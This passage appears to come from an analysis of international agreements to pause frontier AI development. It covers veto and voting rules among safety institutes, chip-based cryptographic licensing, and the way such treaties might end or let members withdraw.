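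Ministers would no longer have to agree on each case, which could save weeks. But the recommendations contain no voting rule for institutes that disagree. Under one sentence, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that development stops if some of them have doubts. Under the next, development should pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that it continues until they agree the risk is too high. As with the three agencies that test suspected systems, the number of institutes needed to stop development would determine how many dangers they miss and how many harmless models they stop.

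The developer's home country might keep a veto in practice. Scholefield and colleagues note that only the institute in that country may be able to run evaluations that need deep access to a model. The other institutes would then depend on its findings, and could hardly overrule it if it withheld or downplayed them. The home government would also have to enforce the pause. The treaty is a good way to prepare a decision, but a government that changed its mind could still delay compliance.

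### Keys built into chips

Some researchers want to enforce a pause through the chips used for training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a scheme, "akin to distributing a veto", in which several parties hold cryptographic keys and a large training run can start only if the required parties sign. If every key is necessary, any holder, such as a government that wants a pause, can block new runs by refusing to sign, without having to persuade the others to stop.

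*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. The speed of a halt would depend on how long each licence lasts. With three-month licences, a new rule could take up to three months to take effect on a chip. If two governments had to sign each licence and one stopped signing, the average chip would run for another six and a half weeks, assuming renewal dates were evenly spread. Weekly licences would reduce that to three or four days, but a technical fault or a diplomatic quarrel could then quickly switch off the chips that run existing AI services.

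Changing the rules on the chips is a separate decision. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. In the version for international agreements, the chips accept new rules only if all the participants, or a large fraction of them, have signed them. If all must sign, one government can block a tighter rule, just as it can on the Executive Council. A better design might let any government stop a dangerous run but require only a large majority to change the rules.

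Key-holding would also create a new kind of holdout. A government far behind in AI loses little when others can't train, so it could withhold its signature until it received money or technology. Limiting the keys to a few countries would reduce this risk, but the countries left out would have less reason to trust the scheme.

None of this is ready for a dispute between major powers. Scher and colleagues think chips that could resist tampering by a capable state are two to five years away. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips. Until then, a pause would need inspectors at data centres.

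### Ending the pause

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets no end date for the pause, and both Council members must consent to raising the limit. They suggest possible conditions, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but leave the details open. If one government thought AI had become safe to develop and the other disagreed, the pause would continue. The second government might be right about the danger, or it might be withholding consent to get export controls lifted.

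Leaving the agreement would be a poor way to avoid this veto. A country must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may still take protective action against it. Scher and colleagues made leaving difficult because they fear that one departure would restart the race.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends nearly the opposite default. The agreement would end after five years. In the meantime, a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development safely, which would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. A government that wanted development to resume could therefore end the pause by refusing an extension.

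That makes the number of parties important. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO, 33 states in all. If each were 98% likely to support an extension and they decided independently, all 33 would agree only about half the time. If the only parties were the United States and China, both would agree 96% of the time. Finke suggests that approval from a smaller group of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase. Applying the same rule to extensions would make them much less likely to fail.

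A fixed end date also lets companies prepare for the restart and lobbyists time their pressure on governments. But it avoids a dispute over whether AI has become safe, which experts could argue about for years. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey was set to end once it met a test of success. More often, they had a fixed term that could be extended, or no time limit but a right to leave. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, for five years only two days before it would have expired.

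Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began could resume training at about the time the data centre was ready. With 12 months' notice, the outsider could have an eight-month head start.

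But four months is also short enough to weaken the pause. If the United States left, China would have little reason to stay, so either could end the pause for both, whatever the rule on lifting it. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up. That would make the pause harder to leave, but reluctant governments would probably find it harder to accept. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, took a middle course by binding its members for about 14 years. After that, any member could end the treaty with two years' notice, as Japan did.
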